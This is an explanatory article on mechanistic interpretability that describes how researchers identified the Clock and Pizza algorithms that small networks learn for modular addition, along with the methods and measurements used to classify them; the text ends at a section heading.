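# Finding, Classifying and Interpreting Unfamiliar Algorithms Learned by Neural Networks

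## What it means to find an algorithm inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training tunes the weights on examples until the function gives good answers, but it doesn't specify how the function should compute them. The steps the network uses to turn an input into an output are its learned algorithm, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as translating a network's inner computations into "human-understandable algorithms".

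Researchers have mostly recognised learned algorithms by their resemblance to ones they already knew, but networks can also learn unfamiliar ones. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one. Some of the networks used the Clock, a procedure that earlier researchers had described. Others used the Pizza, which nobody had described before, and the rest did something that Zhong and colleagues left for future study. They conclude by asking how to "find, classify, and interpret unfamiliar algorithms in a systematic way".

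Finding an unfamiliar algorithm is harder than it may seem, because networks that run different algorithms can be equally accurate. The Clock and the Pizza both reach perfect accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues noticed the second algorithm only because two finer measurements disagreed with what the expected algorithm implied. Classifying means sorting trained networks by the algorithm they run, preferably with a measurement that a computer can repeat over thousands of networks. This can work before anyone understands the algorithms. Interpreting requires an account of the steps that a person can follow, and evidence that the network's parts carry them out.

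The hardest part of the question may be the word "systematic", because a systematic method can't depend on somebody having the right idea. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, points out that people understood even the first algorithm for modular addition only in retrospect.

### What a network computes

A network that adds two numbers modulo 59 has a separate list of numbers, a vector called an embedding, for each of the 59 input symbols. Training sets these vectors, and the network starts with no information that 8 comes after 7. The layers then transform the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a layer combines attention with a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the input. For each position, it computes how much to take from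 every other position and adds up those contributions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear operation and multiplies the result by another matrix. In many small networks the nonlinear operation is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Attention and MLP layers add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A final matrix turns that total into one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

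Anyone who has the weights can recompute all of this to the last decimal. In that sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe, we already know every low-level causal fact about a network, and the knowledge brings little understanding. One of their examples is small enough to show why. It takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three ReLU units:

- y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
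- y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

The whole network has only nine weights, yet few people would see at a glance that it returns the larger of the two numbers. To explain why it does, we have to notice that at most one of y₁ and y₂ is positive, and that the positive one equals the gap between the inputs. The output is therefore half the sum plus half the gap. For 3 and 5, that is 4 plus 1, which is 5. Nobody has a comparable observation that would explain a model with billions of weights.

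Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that a full map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behavior.

### One function, several algorithms

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes, what steps and representations it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register, which adds numbers. It could represent the numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, each with its own rules for adding, and either gears or silicon could carry out those rules. All of these machines add, so knowing that a machine adds is not enough to identify the steps it uses.

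The steps can differ even when the representation stays the same. Here are two programs that add three numbers:

- Program A: s = x + y, then output s + z
- Program B: s = y + z, then output x + s

These algorithms give the same output for every input, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which uses the same task, notes that any input-output task can be solved by infinitely many algorithms, because one can always add useless steps.

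The difference is harmless for exact addition, but it matters more when people can check a network on only some of its inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical behaviour on a test may compute in radically different ways, one through features that generalise and the other through brittle shortcuts. The two will behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and the test results would not have shown this.

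### Templates, and working without one

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods by where they start. Reverse engineering first takes the network apart and then "identifies the roles of network components", while concept-based work "identifies network components for given roles". The same distinction applies to whole algorithms. A researcher working top-down starts with a template, an algorithm they already have in mind, and checks whether the network's parts match it. A researcher working bottom-up starts with the parts and tries to learn what they do together.

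A template makes the search tractable because it gives researchers predictions to test. If a network runs Program A, then some set of its internal values must track x + y regardless of z, so researchers have something specific to look for among thousands of numbers. Knowing how the machine is built also narrows the search. He and colleagues describe the constraint as mutual, since an account of the task limits which algorithms are worth considering, and the physical parts limit which of those the system could run.

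A match is still weak evidence. Different algorithms can share their early steps, as the Clock and the Pizza do, so a researcher who checks only those steps will confirm whichever algorithm they thought of first. The network may also hold the predicted quantity without using it. People are also good at finding plausible interpretations. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which arbitrary directions in a network's internal space were given plausible explanations. They also cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction quite different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Geiger and colleagues use the term "just-so" stories for explanations that are not grounded in how the network works.

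Bottom-up work avoids a fixed template but has other problems. Sharkey and colleagues divide it into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description, with a return to an earlier step whenever validation fails. The first step is unsolved because neurons, attention heads and layers are all poor units. The second often reintroduces a template. Researchers commonly describe a part by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common, and they can only describe this using concepts they already have.

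Researchers have tended to pick tasks that are simple to define and break into parts, a bias that Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability". Attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful. The published successes are therefore weak evidence of how often a search would succeed on a behaviour not chosen for convenience.

### Ablation, patching, probes and causal abstraction

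People who study neural networks can read and overwrite any internal value exactly, which gives them a large advantage over people who study brains or economies. Most of the basic tools rely on this access.

In ablation, the experimenter neutralises part of a network by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures the loss in performance. If the behaviour collapses, the part was necessary for it. The reverse experiment neutralises everything outside a chosen circuit, the subset of parts and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour, and tests whether the circuit is sufficient alone. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. If ablating a part has no effect, the part may still contribute to the behaviour, because redundant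 pathways can compensate for its loss. Even a clear result shows only where the computation happens, not which algorithm it follows.

In activation patching, a more delicate method, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies selected internal values from one run into the other. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying values from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the copied values carry the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method can't detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. It also requires a separate run for each part tested, which takes a lot of compute in large models, so researchers often use approximations there.

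A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. If a probe recovers x + y from the middle layer of an adding network, that layer contains the information, but later layers may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) stresses that a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no causal role. A powerful probe may also compute the quantity itself. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. To test whether the network uses the information, they can erase the direction the probe found and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Probes have a more basic limit for unfamiliar algorithms, because someone must think of a quantity and label the training data with it before a probe can find it.

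Causal abstraction tests a whole proposed program. The researcher matches each of the program's intermediate variables to a set of internal values in the network, then makes the same change in both and compares their outputs. Suppose the network is adding 1, 2 and 3, and the researcher overwrites the values thought to hold the intermediate sum with those from a run on 10, 5 and 6. Under Program A, which adds the first two numbers first, the copied sum is 10 + 5, so the output should be 15 + 3, or 18. Under Program B, which adds the last two first, the copied sum is 5 + 6, so the output should be 1 + 11, or 12. Without this change, both programs always give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* proposes programs like these as hypotheses about GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, along with the possibilities that a given layer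 has summed nothing yet or has summed all three numbers.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the program agree. If it is 100 per cent, the program is an exact abstraction of the network. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers working with large models aim in practice for an approximate abstraction.

This test demands more than correct outputs. Geiger and colleagues condense the three-unit network for the larger of two numbers into a program that checks which number is larger, then returns that one. The program is right on every input, but it fails the test. When the network runs on 3 and 5 with y₁ and y₂ copied from a run on 7 and 2, it returns half of 8 (3 + 5) plus half of 5 (7 − 2), which is 6.5. When the program runs on 3 and 5 with the result of its check copied from 7 and 2, it returns 3,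 because the copied result marks the first number as larger. The outputs differ because the network stores the size of the gap between the two numbers, which the program leaves out.

Causal abstraction has a weakness in how it matches program variables to a network's internal values. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2025 result showing that, if the matching rule is complicated enough, it can fit a chosen program even to a randomly initialised network. The method is also top-down, so it can reject a wrong algorithm or choose between two only after somebody has written them down.

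### Superposition and universality

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store many more features than they have neurons. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored along these directions interfere slightly with each other, which does little harm as long as few are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, single neurons would respond to several unrelated things, as researchers often observe.

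If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers cannot search a network systematically by labelling each neuron, because neurons are the wrong units. Standard statistical methods for finding structure in activations do not solve this problem, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Researchers with a template can sometimes avoid the problem by looking for one predicted direction, but those without a template need the full list of features before they can properly begin searching for an algorithm. Researchers still dispute whether superposition explains what they see in large language models.

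Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on the same or similar tasks converge on the same internal solutions. The extent to which it holds determines how widely a finding about one network applies to others. Without it, researchers would have to analyze each network from scratch. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka hope universality will let researchers apply knowledge from toy models to the largest ones. A catalogue of learned algorithms would also be worth compiling if it already covered the algorithms in most new networks.

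Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which the same algorithms recur under different internal encodings, from a strong version, in which the encodings also converge. They find recurring patterns and circuits that support the weak version. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

Results on modular addition cast some doubt even on the weak version. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same task and data, and found that modest changes to layer width or attention strength were enough to change which algorithm a network learned. But most of the networks that arranged the numbers in a circle used something close to the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, so a catalogue for this task might need several entries and still be short.

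## Two algorithms for modular addition

Addition modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, so researchers can check a network on every one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. Their network had memorised its examples after about 1,400 passes through the data, but needed around 10,000 to add the other pairs correctly. To explain the delay, they worked out which algorithm the network had learned.

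### The Clock

The first clue was that the network's internal values rose and fell in waves as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform breaks a list of values into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embeddings, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength, and later layers used only five of those.

Waves in the embeddings mean the numbers lie on circles. If a number a has coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), it sits on a circle at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. On a clock face, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour adds 30 degrees. With a larger k, consecutive numbers sit k places apart.

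The algorithm then takes three steps:

1. Place a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Add the two angles with the trigonometric identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc, which equals cos w(a+b−c).

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later renamed it the Clock.

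To add 8 and 6 modulo 12, we start with the angles 240° and 180°, whose points are (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0). The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. That point lies at 60°, which is hour 2. Hour 2 scores 1, hours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and hour 8, directly opposite, scores −1. Wrapping past 12 needs no extra step, because 240° + 180° = 420° is the same position as 60°.

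Step 2 is the difficult one for a network because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A matrix can only scale and add its inputs. Attention can multiply because it weights the information from each position by an amount that depends on the inputs. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, two of the four attention heads did this, each at a single frequency. The other two mostly made the embeddings larger.

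One circle would be enough in principle, but its scores are too close together. With k = 14 and modulus 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores from its five circles, and only the correct answer scores high on all five.

To test the account, Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits with a weighted sum of the five predicted waves, which explained 95 per cent of the variance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the model perform much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP with fitted formulas in sines and cosines, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

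They repeated the analysis on networks with other random starting weights, depths, moduli and amounts of training data. Every network that generalised and had been trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seemed to use some variant of the Clock. But all of these networks had ordinary attention, which gave them an easy way to multiply.

### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues removed that way of multiplying. In their Model A, attention is constant: it takes equally from both positions whatever they contain, so all it can do is add the two embeddings. Their Model B has ordinary attention. They trained both on 80 per cent of the pairs modulo 59, and both learned to place the numbers on circles. Model B runs the Clock and Model A runs the Pizza. (One sentence in Section 4 of their paper swaps the two labels.)

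The Pizza starts from the average of the two embeddings, which is the midpoint of the straight line between two points on the circle. By the sum formulas for sines and cosines, this midpoint is

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

So the midpoint lies at half the required angle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The midpoints of all pairs with the same modular sum fall on one line through the centre. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

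To get the answer, the network has to double the angle. It also has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on, because midpoints on both sides can belong to the same answer. Absolute values do both jobs. If t is the half-angle, then

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. Replacing t with t − 45° in the same formula gives an approximation to sin 2t. A network with ReLU units can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

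For a midpoint with coordinates (x, y), the network therefore needs two sums:

- α = |x| − |y|, which is roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b)
- β = |x + y|/√2 − |x − y|/√2, which is roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| sin w(a+b)

It then scores each answer c by α cos wc + β sin wc, as in the Clock's last step. The result is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between the inputs.

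For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the midpoint of (−0.5, −0.866) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.433). Then α = 0.75 − 0.433 = 0.317, and β = 0.837 − 0.224 = 0.612. The point (0.317, 0.612) lies at an angle of about 62.6°. The exact angle is 60°, and the difference comes from the approximation, but the nearest hour is still 2. Hour 2 scores 0.69, ahead of hour 3 with 0.61 and hour 1 with 0.58.

### Opposite pairs and parallel circles

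The extra factor is a weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, α and β are both zero, and every answer gets the same score. The pairs 2 and 8, and 3 and 9, have the same midpoint, even though the three sums are 8, 10 and 0. A single Pizza circle therefore lacks the information needed to distinguish these sums.

With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. Model A had three main circles, with k equal to 17, 3 and 44. On the circle with k = 3, two numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite, and the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is only about 0.03. On the circle with k = 17, the factor for the same two numbers is 0.93. Each circle is a complete copy of the Pizza algorithm, but different pairs are weak on each one. The network adds the scores from all its circles, so a pair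 that is weak on one circle can still get a strong score from another.

This repair depends on the modulus. Modulo 12, the numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on every circle that gives all twelve numbers separate places, so further copies would fail on the same pair. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), which studies how many circles remain after training, concentrates on prime moduli for a related reason: when the modulus isn't prime, some circles don't give every number a separate place.

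Zhong and colleagues found a second repair in Model A, and it would also work modulo 12. Each main circle had a companion circle that placed the numbers at twice the angle, so opposite points on the main circle landed close together on the companion. The companion's score for an answer c is −cos w(a−b) cos w(a+b−c), which is large and positive for the right answer when the inputs are opposite on the main circle. For 1 + 7, the companion places both numbers at 60°, so their midpoint is also at 60°. Because of the minus sign, the highest score goes to the opposite direction, 240°, which is hour 8.

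The companions contributed little to the finished network's accuracy. Model A still got 99.7 per cent of pairs right without them, and only 16.7 per cent with them alone. They mattered slightly more early in training. In a constant-attention network stopped after 600 passes through the data, removing a companion lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that companions form early to cover the weak pairs and that weight decay then shrinks them.

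### How the Pizza came to light

The two measurements that disagreed with the Clock both came from Model A.

The first measurement compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings, which show how the logit changes when each embedding changes slightly. In the Clock, each embedding's gradient depends on the other embedding, so the two gradients generally differ. In Model A they were almost identical. The second measurement compared the logits for correct answers across input pairs. The Clock formula gives every correct answer the same logit, but Model A's correct logits varied strongly with the difference between the inputs.

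Constant attention largely explains both results. A network that mostly receives the sum of two embeddings will respond in much the same way to a small change in either one. Zhong and colleagues also prove that any symmetric combination of the sines and cosines of two angles x and y contains the factor cos((x−y)/2). They therefore define the Pizza by this pattern in the output and don't specify the exact circuit, so "Pizza" is closer to a name for a family of procedures than for a single one.

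Zhong and colleagues used circle isolation to see the pattern more clearly. They ran a principal component analysis on the embeddings to find the directions along which they vary most. They kept only two of those directions, which left the numbers on a single circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. On each of Model A's three circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. This is strong evidence for the Pizza formula because the comparison covered the logits of all 59 answers for every pair of inputs.

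Isolation also showed the effect of the parallel copies. With one circle, Model A got 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With the first six components, which hold three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. The network without its companions scored higher, at 99.7 per cent, perhaps because that test left smaller components of the embeddings in place. Model B reached 100 per cent with six components, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between the inputs.

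After isolation, Model B's correct logits varied with the sum of the inputs, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step, scoring the answers, is imprecise when only one circle remains.

Zhong and colleagues also examined the weights of a simpler Pizza network without attention to see how a network produces these outputs. Most of its hidden units contributed to exactly one circle, so the parallel copies barely interfered with each other. For the first circle, they wrote out all 44 hidden units and their coefficients. The weighted sum was a wave at twice the input angle, as the Pizza algorithm requires, though it had far more terms than the α and β above.

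### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

A list of 44 coefficients confirms that the layer doubles the angle but does little to explain why those coefficients work. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a reason. They studied one-layer transformers with constant attention, again modulo 59, and described every neuron in the MLP by the waves in its input and output weights.

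Most neurons had one dominant frequency. Each neuron's input wave had its own shift, or phase, φ, and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. The phase of each neuron's output wave was almost exactly twice that of its input wave. A neuron with phase φ therefore contributes roughly ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ), times the usual Pizza factor, to the logit of answer c.

Adding these contributions over many evenly spread phases approximates an integral, in the way that thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the integral has an exact value:

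∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c), with φ running from −π to π.

To see why, let θ = φ + w(a+b)/2. The integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)). Expanding the second cosine gives one term in cos 2θ and one in sin 2θ. The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry, and the cosine term integrates to ⅔ cos w(a+b−c). So the doubled phase in the output weights doubles the angle, and the layer does not require the particular combination |cos t| − |sin t|.

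In the main network, the sum over real neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also applied a harder test from work on compact proofs, deriving a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights without running the layer on every input. The limits were 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's size. They are much looser than the true error because the team had no efficient way to account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. Still, any limit below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something real about the layer.

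Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron they counted. Those 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the integral approximation's errors were below 10 per cent on 295 of these.

Their main network had constant attention and, by their analysis, a Pizza mechanism, but the Clock formula fitted its complete logits better, with an R² of 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect fit) against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. They traced the discrepancy to weaker waves in the neurons. About 84 per cent of neurons had a second wave at twice their main frequency, and its contribution to the logits is proportional to −cos w(a−b) cos w(a+b−c). This contribution strengthens the right answer where the Pizza is weakest, so the total is nearly independent of the difference between the inputs.

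That expression is the same as the score from Zhong and colleagues' companion circles. The two groups seem to disagree about how much it matters because they measured different things. Model A usually gave the right answer without its companions, but accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, while the fit depends on the size of every score. Zhong and colleagues also measured their 99 per cent fit after isolating a circle, a step that removes the doubled frequency from the embeddings. A researcher who looked only at the fit to the complete logits would have classified Yip and colleagues' network as a Clock.

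### Sorting networks automatically

To compare many networks, Zhong and colleagues turned the two anomalies into measurements that a computer can repeat.

Gradient symmetricity is based on the first. For an input pair (a, b) and an answer c, let Q be the network's logit for c. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the gradients of Q with respect to the two input embeddings, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The cosine similarity is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

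Distance irrelevance is based on the second. It is the standard deviation of the correct logits among input pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is close to 0 if the difference explains most of the variation, as in the Pizza, and close to 1 if it explains almost none. In a perfect Clock the correct logits would not vary at all, so the result for a real Clock network depends on how the network departs from the formula.

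| | Clock (Model B) | Pizza (Model A) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear operation needed | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Score for answer c on one circle | cos w(a+b−c) | \|cos(w(a−b)/2)\| cos w(a+b−c) |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The paper says distance irrelevance is typically 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock, but it draws the boundary at 0.6 in its plots.

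They then trained networks between Model A and Model B by varying the attention rate, which sets the mix of constant and ordinary attention (0 is all constant, 1 is all ordinary). In a second set of runs, they also varied the network's width from 32 to 512. Plotting the two measures against these settings gives a phase diagram, which shows which algorithm appears at which settings.

The networks mostly learned the Pizza at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones. The boundary was nearly a straight line, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is a single number however wide the network is.

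If that trend continued, a wide enough network would learn the Pizza even with fully ordinary attention. To check, Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024, and after several tries they got one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. This is evidence that the Pizza does not require constant attention, though they don't report how often such networks appear. The result also means that Nanda and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from networks with ordinary attention, does not extend to every such network.

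The change across the boundary is gradual, and some networks score in between. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. A network can also cross the boundary during training. In one network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then faded. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues have since argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) that networks on both sides of the boundary run the same algorithm.

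### The networks outside the phase diagram

The phase diagram covers only networks with circular embeddings. To select them, Zhong and colleagues defined a third measure, circularity. It is based on how well a single wave describes the embeddings along each of the four directions in which they vary most, averaged over those directions. They counted a network as circular if this average was at least 99.5 per cent. Model A and Model B both scored about 99.8 per cent.

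Most networks failed this test, so the classification does not explain them. Only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer networks were circular, as were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 per cent of those with two, three and four layers. The excluded one-layer networks all added perfectly on the held-out pairs. In some, the numbers lay along a line, and in others they formed looping three-dimensional patterns that resemble Lissajous curves, which are traced by combining waves of different frequencies.

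Some of the excluded networks may be less unusual than they seem. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that single-frequency waves describe the neurons well in networks with various designs, depths and moduli. Such a network could use ordinary circles and still fail the circularity test if the main directions of variation in its embeddings mix waves of different frequencies.

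A small change in design produced networks that were harder to classify. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with no attention and one hidden layer, and compared two ways of feeding in the numbers. When the network added the two embeddings, the results were broadly like those above. Networks that received the embeddings side by side were more likely to be non-circular, and their distance irrelevance was generally very high. A high score is supposed to indicate a Clock, but these networks lack the attention that a Clock uses to multiply. In one circular example, the logits resembled the Clock's but did not match them, and Zhong and colleagues did not identify the algorithm.

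## Whether the two algorithms for modular addition are one

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on the same task converge on the same internal solutions. The Clock and the Pizza looked like a counterexample, because they seemed to be unrelated solutions to a task as simple as modular addition. They also suggested that a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, all of which researchers would have to tell apart and interpret.

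Two papers with overlapping authors dispute the counterexample. In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that both algorithms are versions of a more abstract one. In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues went further, arguing that networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention run the same algorithm, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

### One wave per neuron

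Both papers start from a description of single neurons. A simple neuron responds to each of the two input numbers with a wave, and both waves have the same frequency. With w = 2πk/p as before, where p is the modulus and k the frequency, the neuron's value before the ReLU is

cos w(a−s) + cos w(b−t).

The phases s and t are the values of a and b at which the waves peak. The neuron's output weights form a third wave, which peaks at the answer s + t. A neuron with phases 5 and 8 therefore responds most strongly to the pair 5 and 8 and raises the score of 13 the most.

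Neurons with different frequencies look unrelated when we plot their responses to 0, 1, 2 and so on. Remapping makes them comparable by listing the numbers in steps of d. For a neuron with frequency k, we choose d so that k × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus p. In Zhong and colleagues' Model A, for example, p is 59, and the circle with k = 44 has the same waves as k = 15 because 44 + 15 = 59. For k = 15, d is 4, since 15 × 4 = 60. The neuron's responses trace one slow wave when plotted in the order 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on. McCracken and colleagues remapped a neuron from Model A, one from Model B and one from an MLP without attention, and the three curves looked alike.

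They tested the description by replacing real neurons with fitted waves and measuring whether the network still added correctly. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and a combination passed only if all ten kept perfect accuracy. A large share of combinations passed, for MLPs and for transformers with either kind of attention. The simple form was enough in the first layer, but in later layers of transformers they also had to include waves in a + b, the quantity the Clock computes.

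In about a quarter of one large set of MLP runs, a few neurons didn't fit the pattern because they mixed several related frequencies. These neurons seem to matter little, because deleting a whole group of them from one network barely changed its accuracy.

### Exact and approximate remainders

McCracken and colleagues named their abstract algorithm after the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one match modulo 7 × 13 = 91 for every pair of possible remainders, because 7 and 13 have no common factor greater than 1. (The main text of the paper misprints the 13 as 3.) A machine could therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately,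 then finding the number that fits both results.

Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A single wave can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Modulo 66, a wave with frequency k = 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron with that wave responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same wave only almost repeats every six numbers. A neuron that peaks at 0 responds slightly less to 6 and 61, and even less to 12 and 55. The numbers within a few such steps of the peak form an approximate coset.

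In the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, the network uses a few frequencies. For each frequency, its neurons raise the scores of the numbers in an approximate coset around the correct answer. The final layer adds these scores, and the number close to the centre of every approximate coset gets the highest total.

The abstract algorithm describes how both the Clock and the Pizza combine their circles, but not how a network gets from a and b to a + b on one circle, which is where the two differ. McCracken and colleagues accept this in the May paper, where they call the Clock and Pizza circuits "very different" and compare the abstract algorithm to a search procedure that a programmer could implement with different data structures.

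The definition of an approximate coset is also very broad. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer respond only on approximate cosets, but they note that any sinusoidal function would satisfy the theorem. A wave is positive for about half its cycle, so modulo 67 an approximate coset can include 33 of the 67 numbers. The theorem therefore adds little to the evidence from the wave fits.

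The frequencies that networks learn are also ambiguous evidence. In 100,000 MLP runs, networks adding modulo 91 learned frequencies that give exact cosets no more often than others, which led the team to the approximate version. Networks adding modulo 66 did learn exact-coset frequencies more often, and the team calls this strong evidence for the same theory. The frequencies don't test the theory much if either result would have counted as support.

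### How many frequencies are enough

The theory makes a sharper prediction about the number of frequencies, m. If all the circles are equally strong, the right answer scores m. A wrong answer can score nearly as much only if its error comes close to a whole number of turns on every circle at once. With randomly chosen frequencies, each extra circle makes this coincidence much rarer, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to the modulus. The number of circles therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The bound is

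m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1],

where ρ is the desired probability of success and δ is the required lead of the right answer, as a share of m. For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the top is 8.155 + 3.219 = 11.374 and the bottom is 2.447, so m must exceed 4.65. Five random frequencies should therefore give a 90 per cent chance that the right answer, with a score of 5, leads every other by more than 0.5. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine would do.

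The derivation uses several approximations, and it estimates how many frequencies are enough, so a network may use fewer. Model A used only three main circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five for modulus 113, where the derivation gives six with the same settings.

In experiments with moduli up to 4,999, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus. The exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings, which learns every available frequency (29 for modulus 59). Adding trained embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

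Constant-attention and ordinary-attention networks follow nearly the same curve, but this can't show that they run the same algorithm. The prediction depends only on adding up scores from several circles, and both the Clock and the Pizza do that.

### Why the first layer forms a disc or a torus

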